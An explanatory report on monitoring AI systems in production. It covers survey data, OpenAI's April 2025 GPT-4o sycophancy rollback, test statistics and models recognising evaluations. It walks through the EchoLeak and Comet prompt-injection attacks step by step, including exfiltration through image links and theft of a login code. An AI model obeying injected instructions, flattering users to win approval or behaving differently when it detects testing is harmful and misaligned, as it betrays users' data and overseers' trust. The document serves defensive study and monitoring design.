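# Monitoring AI systems in development but not in production: the security consequences

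## What monitoring an AI system means, and why it often stops at release

Monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring it repeatedly or continuously while it runs, so that someone can notice a problem and act. Operators of ordinary software did this long before AI became common, but AI systems add a difficulty. Their behaviour depends heavily on their inputs, so a system that behaved well in tests may behave differently in use. Some organisations nevertheless test an AI system carefully during development and then stop observing its behaviour once it goes live. This is bad for security because most attackers only get access after release.

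Suppose an online shop rents a large language model, a program that generates text, from an outside provider and uses it to build a customer-service assistant. The shop gives the model written instructions, a copy of the returns policy and a tool for looking up orders. When a customer asks about a parcel, the model issues a tool call, which is a request to run a program, query a service or change a file. The order database returns a record and the model writes the reply. This assistant is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

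The engineers first work in a development environment, where they build, train and test the system before real users depend on it. The orders there are invented, and colleagues act as the customers. Before launch, the engineers run a pre-release evaluation, perhaps a few hundred questions with known good answers and some attempts to trick the model. After launch, the assistant is in production, which means it serves real users and acts on real data.

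The line between development and production is not always clear. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of teams that build agents, separates production systems, which their intended users rely on in live operation, from pilots, which go to a controlled group for evaluation, phased rollout or safety testing. But a pilot with two hundred real customers already puts their addresses at risk, so for security purposes it belongs with production.

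In either setting the shop can keep traces. A trace is the linked record of one task: the customer's message, the documents retrieved, the model's outputs, and the tool calls and their results. If the chat platform's log and the database's log have no shared identifier, nobody can tell which message caused which lookup.

### NIST's definition and its six categories

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues. The report defines monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection. It defines post-deployment as "the period after an AI system is put into at least partial working operation", which includes pilots. It covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves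 out wider matters such as how many firms adopt AI. This definition of monitoring is broad enough to include an engineer reading fifty conversations one afternoon after launch, although that would hardly be enough to catch an attack the following week.

The report is based on three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. NIST staff started with 23 papers, then added others by following citations and participants' suggestions. The workshops drew 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium, a total of 216, although the methods appendix puts the total at over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. These methods can show what practitioners find difficult, but they don't reliably show how common each difficulty is, and Rao and colleagues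 don't claim to have measured that. Their literature search closed in June 2025, so it is already dated for such a fast-moving field.

From this material they derived six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies each one to the shop.

| NIST category | What the shop would want to know |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still answer order questions correctly? |
| Operational | Does it respond quickly and without outages? |
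| Human factors | Do customers understand its answers and find them useful? |
| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing it, and where is it vulnerable? |
| Compliance | Does its use of order records comply with privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it leave some groups of customers worse off? |

NIST formally defines security monitoring more narrowly than the table suggests, as measuring where a system is potentially vulnerable to adversarial attacks and misuse. Read literally, this is a search for weak points, which a tester could also do before launch. A security team in production must also notice when somebody exploits one. Rao and colleagues list only one barrier under security alone, deceptive behaviour, meaning that a model may act differently when it can detect observation. They list incident and vulnerability reporting among the problems common to all six categories. There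 is considerable confusion about reporting, and one workshop participant still did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a conventional software vulnerability.

The categories overlap, as NIST acknowledges. Evidence of an attack on the shop's assistant may well be in operational logs kept by a team whose job is to keep the service running.

### What changes at release

A test suite leaves out most of what an AI system will encounter in real use. Engineers write test questions the way they expect customers to ask them, but customers paste in whole email threads, switch languages halfway through and ask about products the company never sold. Even when a customer asks a question that was tested, the test result offers limited reassurance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

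Some of the new users also want the assistant to fail. A fraudster trying to extract a stranger's address can keep going for weeks, automate the attempts and sell whatever works, while a colleague who spends an afternoon on the same task will eventually give up.

Release also connects the assistant to real data. A wrong lookup that would have returned a made-up address in development now discloses where a real person lives. The assistant may also read text written by outsiders, such as supplier emails or product reviews. In an attack known as indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the model in such text, which can be done without a customer account.

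Permissions usually change too. A test version might use a small dummy database, while the live assistant may need access to every order and later, perhaps, the power to issue refunds. If it works through an account that staff also use, the logs may not show who did what. This seems to be a common problem. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. One result, which the alliance put in a headline, was that more than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from those of humans.

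Finally, the assistant changes after launch. The provider updates the model, the marketing department rewrites the returns policy, and an engineer shortens the instructions to save money. Datadog sells monitoring software, and its *State of AI Engineering* draws on usage data from more than a thousand of its customers. The report notes that changes to a model, a prompt or the retrieved material can affect delays, spending and failure rates without an obvious change in the code. A shop that reruns its tests only when the code changes will miss such updates.

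### Why uptime monitoring misses an attack

The shop almost certainly does some monitoring already. Operators of conventional software track whether a service is available, how fast it responds, how much computing power it uses and how many errors it produces. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) warn that these measurements are not enough for systems that learn from data. Such a system can remain available and return technically valid responses while its relevance, fairness or safety deteriorates.

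The same gap can let an attack go unnoticed. Suppose a signed-in customer tells the assistant that she is collecting a parcel for a neighbour and gives the neighbour's order number. The model calls the lookup tool with that number. The tool runs under an account that is allowed to read all orders, so the database returns the record, and the model includes the neighbour's address in its reply. The web server logs a successful request, the reply takes about a second, and the database reports no error. Every indicator on the operations dashboard stays green because each component did its job.

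The trace contains the evidence, provided that it holds the right fields. One field identifies the signed-in customer and another the owner of the order that the tool fetched; in this conversation they differ. A rule that compares the two could raise an alert at the first attempt. (A well-built lookup tool would make the same comparison and refuse the request, which is better still. Monitoring is for the checks that nobody thought of, or that a later update removed.)

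Reading the conversations would not be a full substitute. Naveed and colleagues point out that an agent's final response can conceal invalid tool arguments, or an unsafe action that the agent took to reach a correct answer. The assistant might correctly tell a customer that her parcel arrives on Thursday but also follow a hidden instruction to send her order history to an outside address, and the transcript would show nothing wrong.

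### How many organisations monitor production

A much-repeated figure comes from Gradient Flow, the publisher of a technology newsletter, which ran an online survey from 14 February to 29 May 2025 with sponsorship from the company Pacific AI. It gathered 351 responses through the two organisations' newsletters, industry partners and advertising. Its headline finding is that 48% of organisations monitor their production AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. (Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.)

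The 48% figure is hard to interpret because Gradient Flow does not give the exact question. Further down the same page, it describes the figure more simply as "monitoring AI systems in production". A firm that tracks only accuracy could have answered yes, so the survey doesn't show how many firms look for misuse. Only 30% of the organisations had generative AI in production, so some of the 48% must have been thinking of other kinds of AI, or of a policy for future systems, and some of the rest may have had nothing live to monitor. For small firms, Gradient Flow gives 9% in its key findings and 29% near the end of the page, without explaining the difference.

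Gradient Flow's page on the survey makes clear that 48% of organisations, and 9% of small firms, do monitor. *There's an AI Governance Divide*, a Dataversity article about the survey, reverses the first figure and reports that 48% *don't* monitor. It then says the number falls to "a staggering 9%" among small firms, which would mean that small firms are more likely to monitor than organisations overall.

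Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure from a smaller group in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They surveyed 91 practitioners, recruiting 63 mainly through LinkedIn messages and 28 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. The largest groups lived in Pakistan (35%), Australia (23%) and the United States (20%). Of all participants, 77% said they monitor machine-learning systems in production: 47% used automated techniques, 19% monitored manually, 2% used a mixture, and 9% relied on user feedback, which is of little help against an attack that the victim never sees.

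Security and privacy violations made up 11% of the runtime problems that participants described, well behind poor model performance at 38%. About 40% of participants took three days or longer to find and fix a problem. The survey did not separate finding from fixing, so it doesn't cleanly measure detection delay, the time between a harmful event and the moment someone responsible notices it. By the paper's percentages, about three quarters of those who monitor had run into runtime problems, against roughly half of those who do not. This may be because problems lead people to start monitoring, or because people who don't monitor notice fewer of their problems.

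Other surveys widen the range of estimates. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), practitioners' answers implied that teams monitor fewer than 40% of their models in production, and the most common answer was under 20%. The software company Anaconda surveyed more than 300 practitioners and decision-makers and found that 30% had no formal monitoring in production, according to Help Net Security's *Bridging the AI model governance gap*. In 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance asked about harm instead, in a survey commissioned by the AI security vendor Zenity, and 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Respondents could report only the incidents they noticed, and Zenity sells protection against such incidents.

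None of these figures directly measures how many organisations test in development and then stop. An organisation that doesn't monitor in production may not have tested in development either. To separate the two groups, a survey would have to ask the same organisations about both and publish how many gave each combination of answers.

*State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building and observing agents, comes closest to measuring how many organisations test their agents but don't monitor them in production. The public survey drew 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025, 63% of them from the technology industry. Among respondents' organisations, 52.4% used offline evaluation, which runs an agent against a prepared test set, and 37.3% used online evaluation, which scores the agent's behaviour in live use. Another 29.5% used neither. Among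 respondents with agents already in production, 44.8% evaluated online and 22.8% did not evaluate at all. LangChain does not publish a figure for offline evaluation alone in this group, but if all the remaining respondents evaluated offline, subtraction puts it at about 32%.

That 32% is probably the best available estimate of the development-only pattern, but it overstates the neglect. Of the same respondents with agents in production, 94% had some form of observability and 71.5% had full tracing. Many teams evidently keep records of live behaviour that they never systematically assess, so the records can help with a later investigation but don't alert anyone at the time. The gap between offline and online evaluation has also roughly doubled since the previous edition, LangChain's *State of AI Agents*, which reported 39.8% and 32.5%, although different people answered each time.

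The survey with the soundest sample covers hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey sent to every US hospital. The paper covers non-federal acute care hospitals, 51% of which responded. Of the 1,587 that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% evaluated models for accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored them after implementation. Another 18% answered "don't know" to the question about monitoring, and about 3% said they did none. Counting only hospitals that did so for all or most of their models, the shares fall to 71% for accuracy evaluation and 58% for evaluation or monitoring after implementation. Hospitals look better than technology firms, but the paper reports the two rates separately, and the survey covered accuracy and bias but not attacks.

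Across surveys, roughly a fifth to a half of respondents do not report monitoring AI in production, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as monitoring. It is unknown how many of those who do report it would notice an attack.

### Why firms stop at release

Unlike a pre-release evaluation, monitoring has no end date and no result that somebody is waiting for, and it competes for money with the next product. Participants in NIST's workshops said comprehensive monitoring has significant costs, especially where people must review the output or agents work through long tasks. Some firms skip it for that reason. One participant observed that vendors need customers' support to build monitoring in, because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for it. The practitioners whom Naveed and colleagues surveyed also complained about the work of learning the tools, adjusting alert thresholds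 and dealing with false alarms.

Pressure to release makes this worse. In Gradient Flow's survey, 45% of respondents named prioritizing speed to market as an obstacle to AI governance, as did 56% of technical leaders, who are responsible for delivery dates. Lack of budget (34%) and insufficient internal knowledge (33%) came next. The question was about governance in general, so these percentages are only indirect evidence about monitoring, but they are consistent with what NIST heard about a culture of moving fast even in high-consequence fields.

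It may also be unclear who is responsible for monitoring. "Who should do monitoring?" was an open question at the workshops, and so was who can act on a finding. In the shop, the data scientists who built the assistant have moved on to another project. The operations team looks after servers, and the security team looks after staff accounts. The model provider can see requests to its model but not the order database. Each could reasonably assume that one of the others is watching. Even when an alarm is clear, nobody may act on it. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% of the more than 3,400 professionals polled did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident.

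When responsibility for a system is divided, its logs are also spread among different parties. Rao and colleagues note that logs are hard to collect across distributed infrastructure, where each component keeps its own. To find the lookup of the neighbour's order, the shop would have to join the chat platform's login data to the tool's database queries, and two different companies may hold them. Privacy law can restrict this, because the logs contain the same personal data that the shop is trying to protect. According to Help Net Security, only 26% of organisations in the Anaconda survey had a highly unified set of AI development tools.

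Even a firm with the money and logs for monitoring will find little agreement on how to do it. Workshop participants reported a lack of standards, uncertainty about what to measure, and no clear plan for handling anomalies. Practitioners in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024) described having to build their own tools and choose their own metrics without experience of either. Research offers limited help. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Buyers comparing products must therefore rely largely on vendors' claims.

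Experienced staff could make up for some of this, but they are hard to find. NIST's participants said they had trouble hiring experts and training existing employees, and one warned that organisations without enough experts risk blind spots and overconfidence. Security teams may lack the expertise to identify an attack on an AI system even when they have the logs. For example, an analyst who can recognise the use of a stolen password in login records may see nothing suspicious in a polite request about a neighbour's parcel.

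## A model update that passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models that its chatbot ChatGPT runs on. The update had done well in most of the company's tests. Three days later OpenAI could see that the new version flattered users far too much, and on 28 April it started to withdraw it. This failure of the model's behaviour involved no attacker, but it is useful here because OpenAI documented what its tests had missed.

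OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

### What the update changed

To make an update, OpenAI takes a base model and trains it on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts and rates the answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. Training makes the model more likely to give highly rated answers, so its behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them. Engineers often test small adjustments separately, then combine them and evaluate the result.

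The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal can reward agreement for its own sake. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

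Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which may involve exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. For example, if a user wrote that she was about to resign over a rude email, such a model might praise her courage, whereas a balanced one would check whether she had another job.

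### What the tests showed before release

The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users.

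OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of real users to compare it with the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. But such tests rely on measures like thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. The update had just trained the model on thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to please its raters will probably do well on such measures.

The expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, came closest to finding the problem. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

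The A/B test does not fit neatly into either development or production. Its participants were real users, so the model was already in production for them. OpenAI was measuring their reactions, but its measurements did not cover sycophancy, the behaviour that went wrong.

### Five days in production

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

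OpenAI therefore took about three days from the first release to detect the problem, and some users had the flawed version for up to about five days. OpenAI says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, but it does not say how many of them received the update or which signal convinced it that the update was flawed. In its first account, the company thanks everyone who had spoken up, so public complaints evidently helped.

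Users could complain about the flattery because it was visible in the replies, but the neighbour whose address leaked from the online shop would not have known about the leak. Even for flattery, better records might have shortened the delay. An operator that labels each conversation with the model version and scores a sample for unwarranted agreement can compare the new version with the old one within hours.

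### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests. If a tester draws n requests independently from the same distribution as real use, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same "rule of three" when a side effect never appeared in a trial.

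With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends judging risk at scale by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests, which gives the expected number of failures. At one million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. A system with that failure rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean tests.

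Many published test sets have fewer than 3,000 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean run on it puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.57%, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would produce a clean run 59.4% of the time.

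These figures also assume independent tests, whereas test writers often produce many variants of one question. If the 3,000 prompts came in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, the standard correction would divide their number by 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent tests and a bound of roughly 0.34%. (Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the formula is only a first approximation.)

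The bound applies only to failures that the tests score. If OpenAI had run three million prompts through the updated GPT-4o and scored the answers only for mathematical accuracy, the results would not have bounded how often the model flattered users.

Developers may also worry about kinds of failure they have never seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method for deciding when to stop looking for them. After each test session, the method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid even if developers check it as often as they like and stop testing once it is low enough. But the method assumes a fixed distribution of real use, and a person or program must still be able to recognise a failure when it occurs.

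### Why the bound fails under attack

An attacker does not draw requests at random from that distribution. Suppose that one odd phrasing makes the shop's assistant reveal any customer's address, and that ordinary customers use it once in ten million requests. The chance that 3,000 tests drawn from ordinary use include it is about 0.03%. The tests come back clean and the bound of 0.1% is perfectly correct, since the failure rate among ordinary customers is far lower. Then a fraudster discovers the phrasing and sends it a thousand times. His requests fail every time, and he has a thousand addresses. (Someone who has planted a hidden trigger in the training data doesn't even need to search for it.)

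Kaur argues more generally that if all the harm comes from inputs that the tests almost never reach, a clean result puts no upper limit on harm in a setting where most inputs are of that kind. A developer therefore needs some reason to believe that the tests resemble real use.

Kaur also checked how closely two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to check this against. Even a good collection would cover only attacks that people had already tried.

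### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead because some models can detect when they are being evaluated, a problem NIST's report also raised. If a model behaves better under evaluation than in real use, even a large and realistic test set will give too favourable a result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, including chats and coding sessions, with 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or tested the system. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked well on a calibration sample and used the share of "evaluation" answers as a score.

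The main result is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest release did best.

Because the researchers asked directly, the results measure whether a model can recognise a test when prompted. They don't show that it would do so unprompted, or behave differently if it did. The public transcripts may also differ from any one company's traffic. Other work suggests that models internally distinguish tests from real use even without a direct question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate evaluation prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models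 studied. *EvalDetectBench* also cites experiments in which researchers altered such internal signals and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. It therefore seems reasonable to treat recognition as a real threat to test results, although its effect on any particular test is usually unknown.

A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that some tasks look like tests because of their content. If the same tasks occur in real use, the model will probably be just as suspicious there, so the test is still a fair guide to how it will behave.

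### What tests before release do catch

The GPT-4o case could equally support an argument for better tests before release. The flattery was common enough for users to notice within days, and even small tests are good at finding common failures. By Kaur's figures, if a fault affects 1% of answers, 299 independent prompts leave less than a 5% chance of missing it. OpenAI probably had enough test prompts to find the flattery, but it had no score for sycophancy. Its expert testers also gave some warning before launch, which suggests the decision to release was as much at fault as the tests.

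Researchers who call for monitoring generally want it in addition to testing. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, says that established software tests remain necessary but cover only part of what an agent can do wrong. Only 14 of those papers dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) accepts that tests before release find some kinds of failure, but argues that they can't fully anticipate behaviour in complex surroundings.

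Some harms have to be prevented before release because they can't be reversed. OpenAI could replace a flattering model in a day, but once someone has a stranger's address or instructions for a biological weapon, nobody can take them back. OpenAI says that before it releases a model that may be a frontier model, one of its most capable, it checks whether the model could cause severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

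These harms may also be rare, and random testing is weakest for rare failures. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 0.5% or 1%, and who regards an unsafe release as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 915 test prompts with no harmful response to favour the lower rate strongly enough to approve the release. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the regulator would need 92,097.

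Skilled red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can provide more evidence than a fixed benchmark for less effort. Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that. These percentages are illustrative, and a real team would have to estimate them, for example by attacking a model already known to be unsafe. A hundred linked attempts within one campaign count as one trial, since each depends on what the team learned from the last.

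Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, compare red teaming to acceptance testing in ordinary software and say that both must be followed by continued monitoring. They argue that current red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. In the shop's case, a team that tested only the model could miss a lookup tool with permission to read every order.

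### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to consider blocking a launch over issues such as deception, reliability and personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before general release. OpenAI made these commitments a week after the failure and conceded in the same post that evaluations would not catch everything.

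In June 2026 OpenAI described a further method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Engineers take past conversations from production and have the new model write the next reply. They search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often known kinds occur. After release they can compare the estimates with real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to their predictions before they could see the real usage data.

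The method addresses two of the weaknesses described above, because its test inputs come from real use and contain few signs of a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the method, says the main remaining challenges are simulating enough conversations and detecting misbehaviour in them with enough sensitivity. Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, but OpenAI reports that a public collection of chats also gave surprisingly accurate predictions.

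Simulation makes production records more valuable, because a company that keeps none has no conversations to replay and no way to check its predictions. Simulation helps less against new attacks, because past conversations show how people used the old model and won't include what an attacker sends after finding a new weakness.

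## Instructions hidden in an email: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could obtain private company data by sending an employee one email, without anyone clicking on anything. The attack relied on indirect prompt injection and, unlike the flattery in GPT-4o, gave users almost nothing to report.

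### Why a model confuses data with instructions

When an employee asks such an assistant a question, a program gathers the developer's instructions, the question and any relevant documents, and passes them to the model. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes this input as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes. A sentence in an email therefore reaches the model in the same form as one from the developer, and may influence the output in the same way.

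Older software had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and a badly written program would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats a customer's name as a command. But Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in their case study, *EchoLeak*, that natural language has no strict format that a program could check an email against.

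Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to give that text less authority. This helps, but the model has no fixed rule for reading the markers. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put punctuation-like characters into attacker-controlled text. Models often treated these characters as real boundaries and, for example, attributed a comment to the wrong person.

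A developer also cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users sometimes need it to follow one. For example, a programmer may ask a coding agent to apply the fix that a colleague describes in a comment. Whether the agent should follow a comment depends on who wrote it and what the programmer wanted, and the model has to infer both from text.

### How EchoLeak worked

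The attack began with an ordinary-looking email sent to an employee from outside the company. The employee didn't need to open the email, which had no malicious attachment. Copilot had read access to the employee's mailbox, so it could search the email.

Later the employee asked Copilot about something else, such as an internal project. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers. The search returned the attacker's email along with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions in the email, picked out sensitive details from the internal documents and put them into the address of a linked image.

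The application that displayed the answer fetched the image automatically. The image's address contained the private details, so the request sent them to the attacker's server. Microsoft had safeguards against hidden instructions, outside links and unapproved web addresses, but the researchers' attack got past all three. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

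*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which was found in February 2024 and which Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and ended with private data in a link, but the user had to click the link. EchoLeak was worse because it didn't need the click, which had been the last chance for a person to notice the attack.

### Severity, fix and effect on customers

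Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account or any action by the user.

Aim Security's researchers reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw remained at least partly open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it.

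Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. SC Media made a stronger claim in *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, that nobody had exploited the flaw "in the wild". Microsoft's wording is probably easier to defend, because ruling out an attack designed to leave no visible sign requires detailed records from the whole period. EchoLeak is firm evidence that the attack was possible on a live product, but there is no public evidence that a criminal used it.

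### Why a development environment would miss it

EchoLeak required a hostile email, secrets to steal and access to the open internet, and a development environment usually lacks all three. Colleagues write the messages in test mailboxes, and they rarely write hostile ones. The mailbox also has no secrets in it, so if the assistant did combine an outside email with an internal memo, the result would look like a slightly odd answer about an invented project. Many test systems can't reach the open internet, so a request for an outside image would fail, and an engineer might well blame a quirk of the test network.

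Testing each part separately doesn't help much either, because the leak came from how the search, the model and the display software worked together.

A determined tester could recreate these conditions. Aim Security's researchers found the flaw by attacking the product, but only after thousands of businesses had adopted Copilot. Reddy and Gujral recommend treating every new data source or feature as a new way for attackers to get in, and testing it before and after release.

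### A sample trace

The table shows a trace the assistant might have produced during such an attack. The company and its figures are invented. The fields that would reveal the attack are in bold.

| Step | Event | Origin | Trust level | Link destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee asks for the price limit on the Harrow lease | Signed-in employee | User | None |
| 2 | Search returns a memo: "Do not exceed €410,000" | Company file store | Internal | None |
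| 3 | Search returns an email headed "Lease guidelines" | **Sender outside the company** | **Untrusted** | None |
| 4 | Model answers and adds an image link containing "410000" | Model, using the memo and the email | **Includes untrusted text** | **images.unknown-host.example** |
| 5 | Application requests the image | Display software | Not applicable | **images.unknown-host.example** |

No single field proves an attack, because the assistant probably retrieves outside emails all day and many harmless answers contain links. The warning sign is an answer that draws on both an untrusted email and an internal memo, then links to a host the company has never used. A program can check for that combination without interpreting the email, and the check would work even if the attacker disguised the figure in the link.

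The trust level should come from the mail system's own record of the sender, because experiments reported by The Hacker News show that the model can treat a forged sender name in a message as real. The destination should be the server that finally receives the request, because a link can pass through an approved service first. In a hosted product, the provider runs the search and the model, so customers depend on the provider to record and share these fields.

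A network log alone would contain only step 5, perhaps as a line showing that a laptop requested a small image from an unfamiliar host at 10:42. If the connection was encrypted, the log would normally show the host but not the rest of the address, which contained the figure. An employee's browser may load thousands of images a day, and nothing in that line would connect this request to a lease or an email.

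*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which a user can connect to a Gmail account. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and made the outbound request from there, so the theft could leave no record in the user's browser or on the company's computers.

The conversation may also contain no sign of the attack. In the public red-teaming study *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), competitors had to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the final answer. They succeeded at least sometimes against every model.

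### A browser agent: Perplexity's Comet

An agent that controls a web browser can do more damage than the assistant tricked through EchoLeak, which could only write answers. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can open pages and fill in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that hidden text on a page could take control of Comet's assistant.

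In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrate the attack with a Reddit comment. When the user asks Comet to summarise the page, instructions hidden in the comment make the assistant look up the user's email address, request a one-time login code from Perplexity, read the code in the user's Gmail account, and post the address and code as a reply. Anyone who reads the reply in time can take over the Perplexity account.

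Browsers normally stop one website from reading another, but this protection fails here because the assistant acts with the user's own access to every site. The rule suggested for the sample trace might also fail, because Reddit is a well-known site that the user was already visiting and so would not look suspicious. A better check would compare the assistant's actions with its task, since an assistant summarising a page has no reason to open an email account.

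Perplexity released a first fix within two days, but Brave's researchers found the next day that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was closed. Brave published its account a week later, then added that further testing showed the flaw was still not fully fixed. Like EchoLeak, this was a demonstration by researchers, and they reported no victims.

### An attack in real use: Cline

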